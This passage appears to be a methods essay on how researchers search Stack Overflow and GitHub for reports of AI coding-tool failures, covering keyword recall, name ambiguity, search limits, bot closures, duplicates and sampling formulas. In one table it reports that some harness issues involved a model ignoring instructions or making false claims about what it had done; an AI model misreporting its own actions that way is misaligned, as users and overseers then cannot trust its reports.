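1. They took short phrases from the titles in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, removed the irrelevant ones by hand, and found 60 matching tags on Stack Overflow.
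2. They collected every post with at least one of these tags.
3. They checked these posts against a list of 643 keywords, including spelling variants. A post stayed in if it had at least one keyword and keywords made up at least 1.1% of its words.
4. They searched the remaining posts for the same keywords but set a higher bar, with at least three keywords making up at least 1.7% of the words.

The threshold is higher in the last step because those posts have no tag to support the match. In practice, the percentages matter more than the minimum counts. A 300-word post needs four keywords to pass the third step and six to pass the fourth, so a long post that mentions a flaw briefly can fail.

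On Stack Overflow and a smaller site for security questions, the tag search found 55,889 posts and the text search found another 15,440, so tags alone would have missed at least a fifth of the final dataset. The researchers checked 385 random posts from each of four groups, one for each combination of site and method. Only two of the 1,540 posts were not about security flaws, which is excellent precision, but the check did not measure how many relevant posts both methods missed.

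For a study of an AI tool, the keyword list could include the product's name and its common misspellings, the names of its features, and the text of its error messages. Feature names and error messages would help find posts by users who never name the product. Generic words such as "suggestion" would need to be combined with a second criterion, such as the tag of an editor in which the tool runs.

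Even in a broad search, the choice of keywords can lower recall. To find questions about software architecture, de Dieu and colleagues searched tags, titles and bodies for "architect" and words formed from it. They dropped "design" after a trial search because people mostly used it when discussing programming. The search returned 36,417 posts, and reading them took 21 days of about 12 hours each, or about 25 seconds per post. Including "design" would have added to that work but might have found architecture questions that the other words missed.

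### Estimating recall from a random sample

The most direct way to estimate how many posts a search missed is to read a random sample of the posts it didn't return. For the *PUMiner* study, Le and colleagues first read 385 random posts from all of Stack Overflow and found that 16, about 4%, concerned security. The site had about 17.3 million posts, which implies that roughly 720,000 were about security. The largest earlier dataset, which other researchers had collected with seven tags, held about 30,000 posts. Even if all of those were relevant, its recall was only about 4%, or probably between 3% and 7% allowing for chance in a sample of 385.

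Their own tags and content filter together selected 129,470 posts. They then read 385 of the 17.1 million posts left over and found that about 2.5% were relevant, which implies roughly 430,000 missed posts. The calculation is

recall = 129,470 ÷ (129,470 + 430,000) ≈ 23%

The sample contained only about ten relevant posts, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 35%. The researchers had also checked samples of the selected posts, and fewer than 1% were unclear. The dataset therefore had almost perfect precision but missed about three quarters of the posts it was meant to contain. These estimates depend on a broad definition of security, which included questions about how to build a login page, and recall might have been higher with a narrower one.

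This works less well for a single AI product, because relevant posts are rare. Suppose a keyword finds 142 relevant posts and leaves a million others unread. If a researcher reads 385 of the others and finds nothing relevant, the true share could be as high as 0.8%, or nearly 8,000 missed posts. The sample is therefore almost useless for estimating recall.

Sampling is more efficient where missed posts are likely to be, such as among questions tagged with an editor in which the tool runs. If a search found 142 relevant posts, and 4 of a random 385 from 5,000 unread questions with such a tag are also relevant, the search missed about 52 in that group. Its recall is then at most about 73% (142 of 194), because it may have missed others elsewhere.

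### Estimating recall from two searches

Researchers can also compare two searches of the same site. Suppose a keyword search finds 142 relevant posts and a tag search finds 60, with 54 in both. The first number is how many Stack Overflow posts Zhou and colleagues kept, and the other two are invented.

| | Contains the keyword | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tag | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Does not | 88 | Unknown | Unknown |
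| Total | 142 | Unknown | Unknown |

The keyword found 54 of the 60 tagged posts, or 90%. If it is equally good at finding posts without the tag, then its recall is 90% overall and the total is

142 × 60 ÷ 54 ≈ 158

The two searches together found 148 different posts and, by this estimate, missed about 10. The tag search found 54 of the 142 posts that the keyword search found, a recall of 38%. The keyword search's 90% recall is based on only 60 posts, so from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere between about 80% and 95%.

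A bigger worry is that the keyword may find a smaller share of untagged posts than of tagged ones. People who know a product well enough to choose its tag also tend to name it in the text, while people who don't know which part of their editor has failed may do neither. Both searches then find the same easy posts, and the large overlap makes the keyword look better at finding relevant posts than it is.

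For example, suppose there are 200 relevant posts, 60 with the tag and 140 without it. The keyword search finds 54 of the tagged posts and 88 of the untagged ones, so its true recall is 142 of 200, or 71%. Recall estimated from the overlap is still 90%, and a researcher could not detect the error from the two sets of results. The estimate can also be too low, if many authors leave the product's name out of the text because they have already put it in a tag.

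The comparison is still worth making because it takes little effort and shows which posts the keyword search missed. Reading the six posts found only by tag might reveal a common misspelling or an error message to add to the search. The estimate is more reliable if the second search depends little on how people name the product. For example, a researcher could read every question about a certain editor from a few randomly chosen weeks.

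### Limits on GitHub's search

A search on GitHub can miss posts even if they contain the right word. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*, the interface that programs use returns at most 1,000 results per search, because GitHub built it to help people find the one result they want. The Korean version of the page, *검색에 대한 REST API 엔드포인트*, lists other limits. A query can't exceed 256 characters, not counting operators and qualifiers, and can combine only a few terms with AND, OR or NOT. GitHub searches at most 4,000 matching repositories, the projects it hosts. If a search takes too long, GitHub returns what it has found so far and marks the results as possibly incomplete.

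Studies get around the limit of 1,000 by splitting one search into many. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in the software that prepares AI models to run on hardware, needed 3,908 issues from the JAX project. It searched by creation date, one year at a time, and no year had more than 728 issues. It also checked that the yearly totals added up to the number retrieved. Every issue has exactly one creation date, so this method neither skips issues nor counts them twice.

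File searches have to be split by something other than date. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) covers programs that use a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. To find them, the researchers split their search by file size in steps of 50 bytes, which took about 7,000 requests. They then collected 9,742 closed issues from the projects they had found. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) searched GitHub for code with a particular security flaw. The researchers kept adding words to the query until it returned fewer than 1,000 results, taking the words from files they had already found and avoiding very common and very rare ones. Unlike a split by date, this method can miss a file that contains none of the added words.

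If a study doesn't split its searches, the limit of 1,000 results can distort comparisons between tools. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) studies how programmers credit AI tools in the descriptions of their code changes. Its searches for "copilot" often reached the limit, while those for less common tools such as CodeWhisperer did not. If one tool had 10,000 mentions and another had 900, a study that ran one search for each would collect 1,000 and 900, and the tools would look almost equally popular.

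Zhou and colleagues retrieved 4,057 issues, so they must have split their search or found the issues another way, but they don't explain which. Anyone repeating the search would need the exact queries and dates, and the number of results for each query.

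## Other meanings of a product's name, and passing mentions

Zhou and colleagues discarded 4,340 of the 5,661 posts they collected about Copilot. Most of the discarded posts contained the tool's name but no usable information about it. Such false matches occur when the name has another meaning, another product has the same name, or the post mentions the right product only in passing.

### Three kinds of false match

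The search for "Copilot" returned posts about the co-pilot of an aircraft. "Cursor", the name of an AI code editor, is a worse search term, because programmers also use the word for the mark that shows where they are typing, the mouse pointer, and an object that steps through the results of a database query. Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, searched VSCode's issue tracker for AI-related terms, including "Cursor", and collected 43,806 issues. When they grouped these by topic, one group of 708 issues was about cursors, pointers and other parts of the editor's interface. They left "GPT" out of their GitHub queries because it also matched words such as "Egypt".

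OpenAI has used the name Codex for two products, first for the 2021 language model behind the first version of Copilot and later for a coding agent. A complaint from 2022 that "Codex writes broken code" is not evidence about the agent. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) specify that the Codex they found in 11 studies is the model family, not the agent. Even the model family is a loose category, since they include both the early code-davinci-002 and the much newer Codex 5.1.

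Passing mentions are about the right product but contain no information about how it works or fails. Zhou and colleagues give the example "You can try using Copilot, which is amazing". In a sample of 300 issues from the VSCode search, 44.7% mentioned an AI term only incidentally. Most of these were ordinary editor bug reports that contained the word "copilot".

Whether a mention is usable depends on the research question. In *Unveiling ChatGPT's Usage in Open Source Projects*, Tufano, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2024) looked for developers who had used ChatGPT in their own programming work, so an issue about a chatbot feature built on ChatGPT was a false match. The same issue could be good evidence for a study of how ChatGPT fails inside other products.

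### Why a low retention rate does not measure ambiguity

Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the discarded posts used "Copilot" to mean something else and how many only mentioned GitHub's product in passing. We therefore can't infer how ambiguous the name is from their low retention rate for GitHub issues, 11.7%. Even in the forum category for Copilot, where nearly everyone must have meant GitHub's product, they discarded 219 of the 925 discussions. Passing mentions are probably more common elsewhere on GitHub, where Copilot is not the topic, and could account for many of the discarded issues. The researchers had to read the posts anyway, so recording a reason for each rejection would have shown how many posts were of each kind with little extra work.

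The word "architecture" causes similar trouble on Stack Overflow. De Dieu and colleagues wanted questions about software architecture, but people also use the word for the design of a processor or the arrangement of an array. The researchers checked all 36,417 posts by hand and kept 13,205, or 36%. They also required at least one answer and a score of at least 1, so the 36% doesn't measure ambiguity either. They would have rejected an unanswered question even if it was plainly about software architecture.

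### File names and other markers

Researchers sometimes search project files for traces of a tool instead of searching posts for its name, for example to find projects whose issues are worth reading. File names can be ambiguous too. Users of the coding agent Aider often put its instructions in a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but many other projects use that name for coding rules meant for people. Robbes and colleagues found that most files with that name contained rules for people, so they dropped it from their list of markers.

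AGENTS.md was originally the default instruction file for the Codex agent, but a growing number of other agents now read it. A project with this file probably uses some coding agent, though not necessarily Codex. A study that treated the file as a sign of Codex would count some users of other agents as Codex users.

More distinctive markers can be very precise. *Agentic Much?* (2026) used markers to study how widely GitHub projects have adopted coding agents. Annotators checked 399 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) and 399 pull requests that the markers had attributed to agents. Only 0.5% to 1% of these attributions were clearly wrong, and another 3% were borderline. The annotators at first rejected eight of the commits, but a further review found evidence that three of those were probably the work of agents.

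Users who complain about a tool seldom leave such a marker. The nearest equivalent is an exact error message or the technical identifier of an extension, and many posts have neither. Researchers studying failures therefore usually have to search for the product's name and then remove the false matches.

### Context words and date limits

A context-word filter keeps or removes posts based on the words near the product's name. A researcher could build one for "Cursor" by reading a few hundred matches, noting which words tend to appear in the relevant ones and which in the others, and turning these into rules. The rules might require "agent", "model" or "subscription" near the name and exclude posts that contain "mouse" or "SQL". The researcher should then read a sample of both the removed and the kept posts, since a complaint about the AI editor can also mention a mouse.

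Nearby words can help distinguish an aircraft from a coding assistant, but they are much less useful for filtering out passing mentions, because a report of an ordinary editor bug uses much the same vocabulary as a report about Copilot. Rumriankit and colleagues found that 55% of their sample of VSCode issues was relevant without any filter, and that filtering by nearby words could raise this to at most 60%.

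They instead trained a classifier on 300 issues they had annotated. It converts the text of an issue into numbers that represent its meaning, then estimates whether the issue is really about AI. On issues held back from training, it had a precision of 79% and a recall of 84%, a clear improvement. However, about a fifth of the issues it kept were still irrelevant, and it missed about a sixth of the relevant ones.

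Date limits are simpler. Zhou and colleagues took only posts written after Copilot's technical preview began, since "copilot" in any earlier post had to mean something else. The earlier posts can still help estimate how many later matches are false. Suppose a search finds 300 matches in the year before a product's launch. All of them are false, and if people keep using the word in its older sense at the same rate, about 300 matches in each later year will be false too.

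For Codex, a date limit can separate most posts about the 2021 model from posts about the agent, though people still write about old products. It doesn't help distinguish the agent from newer models that are also called Codex. A thread opened in 2022 may have comments from 2026, so the limit should apply to the date of the comment that describes the failure, not just the date of the thread.

### Filtering by the words around "ChatGPT"

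Tufano and colleagues developed a more systematic way to use context. They read short phrases before reading any posts in full.

1. On June 12, 2023, they collected every commit, pull request and issue on GitHub that contained the word "ChatGPT", a total of 233,988 items. Most turned out to be false matches, largely from projects that offered ChatGPT to their own users.
2. They extracted every sequence of two or three words that began or ended with the name. The title "Used ChatGPT to implement tests" yields "used ChatGPT", "ChatGPT to" and "ChatGPT to implement".
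3. They read the sequences that appeared in at least 0.02% of the items, or about 47 of them, and judged whether each suggested that a developer had used ChatGPT for a task. "ChatGPT to generate" passed and "ChatGPT API integration" failed. They kept 34 sequences.
4. They removed items that contained none of the 34, items from projects that fewer than ten GitHub users had starred, and duplicates. This left 1,501 candidates.
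5. Two people independently read each candidate, and two others settled the disagreements. They kept 467.

Even after the word-sequence filter, only 31% of the candidates were relevant. The share was 49% for pull requests, 31% for commits and 22% for issues, so the method worked worst on issues, which studies of failures use most. The two readers disagreed about relevance in 17% of cases, so some false matches are hard to recognise even when the whole post is read.

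The filter's recall is unknown because the researchers report no check of the items they removed. A phrase that appeared in fewer than 47 items could not qualify, however clearly it described someone using ChatGPT.

The group repeated the exercise in January 2025 and added Copilot (Tufano, Pepe and colleagues, 2026, *Developers and Generative AI*). They started with 1,179,653 items and reduced them to 35,572. Most of the remaining Copilot items contained standard text, such as "generated by copilot at", so the researchers could sort them automatically. They read samples of the rest and found that 343 of 728 ChatGPT items (47%) were relevant, compared with 281 of 933 Copilot items (30%). They had wanted 329 relevant Copilot items but stopped early because there were so many false matches.

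### How many false matches a good filter leaves

Suppose a researcher applies an automatic filter with 95% recall and 95% specificity to the 4,057 GitHub issues that Zhou and colleagues found, of which 473 were relevant. The filter keeps 449 of the 473 relevant issues (95%) and 179 of the 3,584 irrelevant ones (5%), so 28.5% of the 628 issues it keeps are irrelevant.

The same filter would do much better on the other two sources in the study, because more of their posts were relevant to begin with.

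| Source | Collected | Relevant | Relevant posts kept | Irrelevant posts kept | Share of result that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | 4,057 | 473 | 449 | 179 | 28.5% |
| Stack Overflow posts | 679 | 142 | 135 | 27 | 17% |
| GitHub discussions | 925 | 706 | 671 | 11 | 2% |

Better recall would hardly help with the issues. Even if the filter kept all 473 relevant issues, 27% of those it kept would still be irrelevant. To reduce that share to 5%, its specificity would have to exceed 99.3%.

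A precision figure from one dataset can therefore be badly misleading in another. The VSCode classifier's precision of 79% comes from a collection where more than half the issues were relevant. Its precision and recall imply a specificity of about 72%. With the same recall and specificity on Zhou and colleagues' 4,057 issues, it would keep about 397 relevant issues and 990 irrelevant ones, and its precision would be 29%.

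An automatic filter is much safer for reducing the reading than for replacing it. With the 95% filter, a researcher would read 628 issues instead of 4,057. Careful reading could then remove nearly all of the 179 false matches, but it could not recover the 24 relevant issues that the filter lost.

### When false matches bias the findings

False matches take time to remove but do not distort the results if someone recognises and removes every one before counting. In the VSCode sample, bug fixing was the theme of 31.7% of the issues before filtering and 49.1% afterwards. Leaving out the issues that the annotator had marked as incidental changes these figures to 57% and 56%. The false matches had lowered every theme's share, and setting them aside was enough to correct this.

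False matches that nobody recognises are more harmful. If c is the share of a dataset that is wrong, then for any category of failure

reported share = (1 − c) × share among relevant posts + c × share among false matches

Suppose crashes make up 20% of the relevant posts but 60% of the false matches, because many false matches are crash reports about other software that mention the tool. If the share of false matches, c, is 28.5%, crashes will appear to make up 31% of the tool's failures. If crashes were equally common in both groups, their reported share would be correct, but the total number of failures would still be too high.

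Comparisons between tools go wrong when one name is more ambiguous than another. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of coding agents in commits cited by security advisories, which are public notices about security flaws. One rule searched the list of co-authors for the names of agents, including Devin, which is also a common first name. Their rules matched 498 advisories. They checked these by hand and rejected 29 (6%), all of which had matched because of two human programmers called Devin.

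Nearly all of the 6% overall error fell on one tool, the Devin agent. The two programmers had produced false matches in 33 advisories, four of which stayed in the study because of other evidence of AI use. Only three advisories involved the Devin agent, but without the check it would have appeared in about 36, three times as many as Codex's 12. One of the programmers, who worked on a single project, was responsible for 32 of the 33 false matches, so a small random sample from other projects could easily have missed the problem.

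False matches can distort a trend even if their number stays the same each year. The VSCode search returned 1,171 issues from 2021 and 20,278 from 2025, mainly because the editor had gained many AI features. If 300 of the matches each year were ordinary bugs involving the mouse pointer, their share would fall from 26% to about 1.5%. A similar decline occurred in the actual data, where "mouse cursor, pointer" fell most steeply among the topics that Rumriankit and colleagues had checked and found coherent. A researcher who took that topic to be about the Cursor editor would have concluded that complaints about the editor were disappearing. In the unfiltered issues, 17 of 122 topics declined significantly, but none did after the researchers applied the classifier and grouped the remaining issues again.

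## Choosing among the reports that were found

Posts about the right tool may still be too numerous to annotate, and many will be feature requests or questions, so researchers filter them again. Two of the 2026 studies of coding agents downloaded whole issue trackers, then filtered the issues by very different rules.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, started from issues that had a bug label and were closed by December 12, 2025. Two of the researchers independently read each issue and removed duplicates, issues about obsolete versions or abandoned features, test issues the developers had created, and reports that did not describe a real defect, such as user mistakes.

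| Tool | All issues | Closed, with a bug label | Studied | Studied, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 | 16% |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 | 4% |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 | 31% |
| Total | 26,675 | 6,051 | 3,864 | 14% |

The reading removed 2,187 issues, or 36% of those that passed the first filter. The study gives no separate counts for duplicates and user mistakes among them.

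Chen and colleagues looked for a narrower kind of failure, which happens only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They collected all open and closed issues filed in four projects until April 2026. They used keyword rules to discard feature requests, questions and documentation suggestions, and then bugs that could not involve a model call, such as a failed installation. Next, they applied an engagement filter, which keeps only posts with enough comments, commenters or linked code changes, and read the remaining issues.

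| Issues left after each step | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 8,523 | 12,662 | 9,314 | 1,874 | 32,373 |
| Bugs | 6,290 | 4,434 | 6,365 | 1,072 | 18,161 |
| Could involve a model call | 2,428 | 2,802 | 5,308 | 750 | 11,288 |
| Enough discussion | 963 | 1,201 | 545 | 328 | 3,037 |
| Depended on a model response | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |

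### Closed issues

Zhang and colleagues chose closed issues so that each report would include enough discussion, an account of how it was resolved, or confirmation of a defect. On Claude Code's tracker, closure is weak evidence of any of these, because bots close many of the issues.

azkore (2026), in *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale*, estimates that bots made between 49% and 71% of the 26,792 closures up to March 14, 2026. Claude did the counting and the writing at a user's request, but the sums are easy to follow. The lower figure counts closed issues labeled "duplicate" (10,069) or "stale" (3,147). The higher one adds those labeled "autoclose" or "invalid" and may be slightly too high, since some reporters close an "invalid" issue themselves.

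These figures don't apply directly to the earlier study, because the tracker more than doubled in size between December and March. But the commit history suggests that Anthropic restored its automated workflows for finding duplicates around October 2025, before the study's cut-off.

Until early 2026, one of the bots also closed issues a fixed time after they received a label such as "stale", even if a person had replied since. Anthropic corrected this and exempted every issue with at least 10 upvotes from closure for inactivity, where previously only feature requests could be exempt. Popular failures that nobody has fixed now stay open, so anyone who repeats the study with newer data will miss them if they include only closed issues.

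An issue can be closed without the bug being fixed. Starting in January 2026, Claude Code users reported that the names they had given to sessions disappeared, or that they couldn't resume old sessions. azkore lists 12 related issues. By mid-March, seven had been closed, four of them as duplicates and one as stale, but the naming bug remained. A study that selected closed issues and dropped the duplicates would have kept three of the 12, none with a confirmed fix.

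The maintainers of Next.js, a popular kit for building websites, have run into the same problem. They used to close issues automatically after two years without activity, later 18 months. Hernanz (2026) explains in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that the team found inactivity was a poor sign of irrelevance and that it had closed some reports it should have kept. In August 2026 the team had an AI agent investigate the whole backlog, with maintainers reviewing the evidence. Of the 1,462 issues closed over the next few weeks, 37% concerned bugs that were already fixed, 19% were duplicates and 16% described expected behaviour. The rest were no longer reproducible (6%), concerned unsupported versions (5%) or were closed for other reasons (17%). The mix may be different for everyday closures, since this was a clear-out of old issues.

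A closed-only rule also over-represents failures that developers deal with quickly. Suppose a tracker is ten months old and has received 100 reports a month of each of two kinds of failure. Developers close the first kind after one month and the second after six. By then, 900 reports of the first kind are closed and 400 of the second, so the second kind makes up 31% of closed reports but 50% of all reports. This bias is worse for AI tools because they are young and their trackers are growing fast.

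Some failures are much harder to fix than others, so keeping only issues with a confirmed fix could skew the sample toward the easier ones. Chen and colleagues recorded which of their 255 issues led to a harness change that developers accepted (62 did), so their data can be used to test this directly.

| What the model did | Share of all 255 issues | Share of the 62 with an accepted fix |
|---|---|---|
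| Ignored an instruction | 26% | 18% |
| Passed an unexpected value to a tool | 24% | 35% |
| Made a false claim about what it had done or seen | 8% | 2% |

A study restricted to fixed issues would have included only one of the full set's 20 examples of a model making false claims. Developers can fairly easily add a check for a missing value, but a small code change can't stop a model from inventing things.

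A better approach would keep both open and closed issues and record why each closed one was closed. GitHub's event history shows which account closed an issue. azkore found that looking this up for all 26,792 closures would exceed GitHub's limits for a single session, but the 3,536 closed bugs in the study should be manageable.

### Duplicates

Whether to remove duplicates depends on what a study is counting. For a list of distinct defects, it makes sense to count each one once. For an estimate of what users run into, the duplicates are some of the most useful data in the tracker. An invented tool with 100 defects and 450 reports might look like this:

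| Kind of failure | Distinct defects | Reports | Share of defects | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 10 | 300 | 10% | 67% |
| Wrong output | 30 | 60 | 30% | 13% |
| Display | 60 | 90 | 60% | 20% |

Display problems account for the most distinct defects, but users report login failures more than three times as often. A study that removes duplicate reports and then concludes that "users mostly struggle with the display" has confused the number of distinct defects with the number of reports.

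Reports on real trackers are uneven in the same way. Gemini CLI issue 13292, in which a session crashes and every later prompt returns the same error, is the main thread for many duplicate reports. LangChain issue 1358, a crash when the harness cannot read the model's reply, has 124 thumbs-up reactions and 81 comments. Chen and colleagues count each as one issue, the same as a report that three people commented on.

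Zhang and colleagues removed issues "marked as duplicates", so their final numbers depend on how thoroughly each team marks them. Unmarked duplicates could still be in the data, so some defects may be counted more than once, and this may happen more for some tools than for others. On Claude Code's tracker, a model checks every new issue for duplicates, and a bot closes the issue three days after a duplicate warning unless the person who filed it objects. If the model picks the wrong match, a separate defect can be excluded from the study as a duplicate.

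OpenAI's *Add issue deduplicator workflow (#4628)* introduced a milder version for Codex. The workflow compares each new issue with up to 1,000 recent ones and posts possible matches as a comment. *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex repository, dates the change to October 2, 2025, about ten weeks before the study's cut-off.

Some duplicates now never reach the tracker. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a feature, in public preview since June 2026, that shows users up to three similar issues while they fill in the form for a new one. They can then decide not to continue. A drop in reports after a project starts using the feature could therefore mean that more people recognised their problem in an existing thread, rather than that the system failed less often.

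Researchers can merge duplicate reports into one record and store the number of reports, different reporters and reactions. They can then publish each kind of failure's share of the merged records and its share of all reports.

### Engagement filters

Chen and colleagues filtered by engagement so that annotators would have enough context to work out what had happened. This is reasonable, since a two-line report with no replies may be impossible to annotate. But the number of commenters also depends on how many people share the problem, and the effect can be drastic.

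If each person affected by a failure had a 0.5% chance of commenting on its issue, independently of the others, a failure affecting 1,000 people would get five commenters on average and have an 88% chance of reaching the three needed to enter the study. A failure affecting 100 people would average half a commenter and have a 1.4% chance. A tenfold difference in the number of people affected would thus become a sixtyfold difference in the chance of entering the study. Failures that depend on one person's files and a long session will mostly be excluded, even if there are many different ones. New issues are also less likely to qualify because they have had less time to attract comments.

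The thresholds also differed by project:

| Project | Requirement | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A linked pull request or at least three commenters | 963 of 2,428 (40%) |
| Gemini CLI | A linked pull request or at least three commenters | 1,201 of 2,802 (43%) |
| LangChain | A linked pull request and at least three commenters | 545 of 5,308 (10%) |
| CrewAI | A linked pull request and at least one commenter | 328 of 750 (44%) |

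Here, "commenters" means people other than the issue's author. The researchers adapted the rule because issues for Codex and Gemini CLI attract many comments but rarely a linked pull request, while LangChain and CrewAI have fewer but more technical discussions. They relaxed it for CrewAI because its tracker is small. As a result, a LangChain issue was about a quarter as likely to pass as an issue from any other project.

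The engagement filter affects the pooled results. LangChain supplied 47 of the 255 issues, or 18%. If the issues that failed the filter were like those that passed it in the same project, the four projects would have had about 957 such issues, and LangChain would have supplied 458 of them, or 48%. Weighting the projects accordingly would lower silent errors from 42% of the total to 31% and raise crashes from 28% to 46%, so crashes would replace silent errors as the most common symptom.

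The weighted figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Issues with little discussion probably differ from the others, and crashes and silent errors may attract different amounts of comment. But a ranking that changes after correcting for one threshold can't safely support claims about agents in general. This problem affects the percentages for each project less, since the same rule applied to every issue within a project.

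Requiring a linked pull request must also have raised the share of issues in which users had written a pull request for the harness. The study reports that share as 114 of 255 issues (45%) and concludes that users tend to favour fixing the harness. But all 83 issues from LangChain and CrewAI had to have a linked pull request to be included, although users did not necessarily write all of those pull requests.

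Bots can interfere here too. The Codex bot flags possible duplicates in a comment, so if the filter counted it as a commenter, some Codex issues needed only two people to reach the threshold. The researchers excluded bots when they studied how users and developers responded, but they don't say whether they did so for this filter. This question will come up more often, since Gemini CLI's triage bot now comments on issues before closing them automatically, according to the tool's release notes for August 6, 2026.

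### One number, four denominators

The introduction of Chen and colleagues gives the share of failures that depend on a model response as 8.4% "of all actively discussed issues". The same 255 issues can yield several other percentages:

| Denominator | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enough discussion, after the earlier filters | 3,037 | 8.4% |
| Bugs that could involve a model call | 11,288 | 2.3% |
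| Bugs | 18,161 | 1.4% |
| All issues | 32,373 | 0.8% |

The 8.4% is correct for its denominator, but that denominator is described too broadly. It consists of 3,037 discussed bug reports that could involve a model call. The keyword rules had already removed other actively discussed issues, such as a feature request with fifty comments. Including those issues would lower the share, unless they contained many failures of this kind that the keywords had missed.

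The 0.8% is also a poor estimate for the whole tracker, because it counts every unread issue as irrelevant. The researchers did not read the 8,251 issues that passed the keyword rules but lacked discussion. If each project had the same proportion of relevant failures among these issues as among those that were read, the total would be about 957, or 3% of all issues. The true share could be higher still, because the keyword rules discarded another 21,085 issues. If 1% of those were relevant, the rules discarded about 211 relevant issues, nearly as many as the study found.

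If the annotations are right, 0.8% is a minimum. The 3% figure is a rough estimate that depends on unread issues resembling the ones people discussed.

### Tracker labels and keyword rules

Both studies cover Codex and Gemini CLI, so it is possible to compare how many issues each rule counts as bugs.

| Rule | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with a bug label (to December 2025) | 1,897 of 3,883 (49%) | 618 of 7,988 (8%) |
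| Kept as bugs by keyword rules (to April 2026) | 6,290 of 8,523 (74%) | 4,434 of 12,662 (35%) |

Codex's tracker is half the size of Gemini CLI's but has three times as many bugs by the first rule and 1.4 times as many by the second. Bugs make up a larger share of Codex's tracker under both rules, but the gap between the tools depends heavily on the rule.

The comparison is imperfect because the second study collected issues for about four months longer and also included open issues. During those months, Codex's tracker more than doubled and Gemini CLI's grew by more than half. Part of the difference between the rows must come from bugs that were still open in December.

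If 35% of Gemini CLI's 7,988 issues in December were bugs, there were about 2,800, and the first rule found 22% of them. If the rule missed the other 78% only because it excluded open issues, all of those bugs must still have been open. The same calculation for Codex gives about 2,870 bugs, of which the first rule found 66%. Gemini CLI's developers may have closed only 22% of their bugs, but the labels probably also contributed to the low share found.

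Those labels come from a Gemini model, not from the people who reported the problems. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* describes how the model reads the title and text of each new issue and applies one label for its kind, such as "kind/bug", "kind/enhancement" or "kind/question". It does this immediately, before anyone has discussed the issue. A November 2025 copy of the document describes the same process, so the system was in use during the period that Zhang and colleagues studied. The 8% therefore partly reflects how a model applied Google's guidelines.

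A simpler explanation may be that the search looked for the exact label "bug" and missed this one, whose full name is "kind/bug". Zhang and colleagues don't list the label names they searched for, so readers can't rule this out.

The two rules also treat unclear issues in opposite ways. A label rule includes an issue only if it is labeled as a bug, so it misses unlabeled bug reports and tends to undercount. The keyword rules of Chen and colleagues discard feature requests, questions and similar issues, so an issue with none of the expected words stays in as a bug, which tends to inflate the count. The true figure for Gemini CLI may well be between 8% and 35%, though labels and keywords can each be wrong in both directions.

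To settle the question, a researcher could take one snapshot of the tracker, apply both rules to every issue, and read a random sample from each of four groups: issues classified as bugs by both rules, by the label rule only, by the keyword rule only, and by neither. The last group is the easiest to skip, but it is the only one that can contain bugs both rules miss.

### How many issues to read

After filtering, Zhang and colleagues needed a sample from which to build their first set of categories. They used a standard formula for estimating a percentage:

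n₀ = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected share of issues in a category, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.2 and e = 0.05,

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 245.9

This is the sample size for a very large population. When the population is small, each issue read is a noticeable part of the whole, and a smaller sample is enough. The finite-population correction adjusts for this, where N is the number of issues in the filtered set:

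n = n₀ ÷ (1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ N)

For Claude Code, N is 2,343, so n = 245.9 ÷ (1 + 244.9 ÷ 2,343) ≈ 222.6, which rounds up to 223. The same calculation gives the study's other two sample sizes.

| Tool | Filtered set (N) | Needed if p = 20% | Needed if p = 50% | Margin with 200 issues, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2,343 | 223 | 331 | 5.3 points |
| Gemini CLI | 329 | 141 | 178 | 3.5 points |
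| Codex | 1,192 | 204 | 291 | 5.1 points |

The researchers then read 200 issues for each tool to keep the samples the same size. That is slightly fewer than the formula requires for Claude Code and Codex, but the loss of precision is trivial.

The choice of p matters more. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so researchers who don't know the share in advance usually assume 50%. Without the finite-population correction, this gives a sample size of 385, which is how many posts Le and colleagues read in each of their samples. Assuming 20% understates the margin of error for the largest category in this study, since 67% of the bugs were failures of a core function. For a share that large, 200 Claude Code issues give a margin of about 6 points.

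These margins don't apply to the study's published percentages, however, because the researchers went on to annotate all 3,864 issues. They used the samples to discover categories, and the formula doesn't calculate how likely a sample is to include at least one example of a rare kind of failure. If five of the 2,343 Claude Code bugs were of a certain kind, a random sample of 200 would have a 64% chance of containing none of them. The researchers reduced the risk of missing a category by adding new ones when a later issue didn't fit, which works as long as annotators notice the misfit instead of choosing the nearest existing category.

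Chen and colleagues built their first categories from even less. Two of them each sampled 5% of the 3,037 discussed issues, or about 152. At a rate of 8.4%, each sample would have contained only about 13 failures of the kind they were studying. With eight kinds of model behaviour and five symptoms to find, they must have relied on adding categories later, which they also did.

A margin of 5 points is also too wide for measuring rare categories. Security bugs made up 1.7% of the full set, so a sample of 200 would contain three or four. If it contained three, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. Estimating a 2% share of Claude Code issues to within 1 point would require reading about 570 of them. Searching separately for rare but serious failures is usually better than enlarging a general sample.

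The formula treats the filtered set as the whole population, so the margin of error doesn't account for the issues that the filters removed. If a filter keeps 40% of a tool's bug reports, and silent errors make up 10% of the kept reports but 30% of the removed ones, then silent errors make up 22% of all the reports. A team that reads every kept report will find 10%, even though it has no sampling error.

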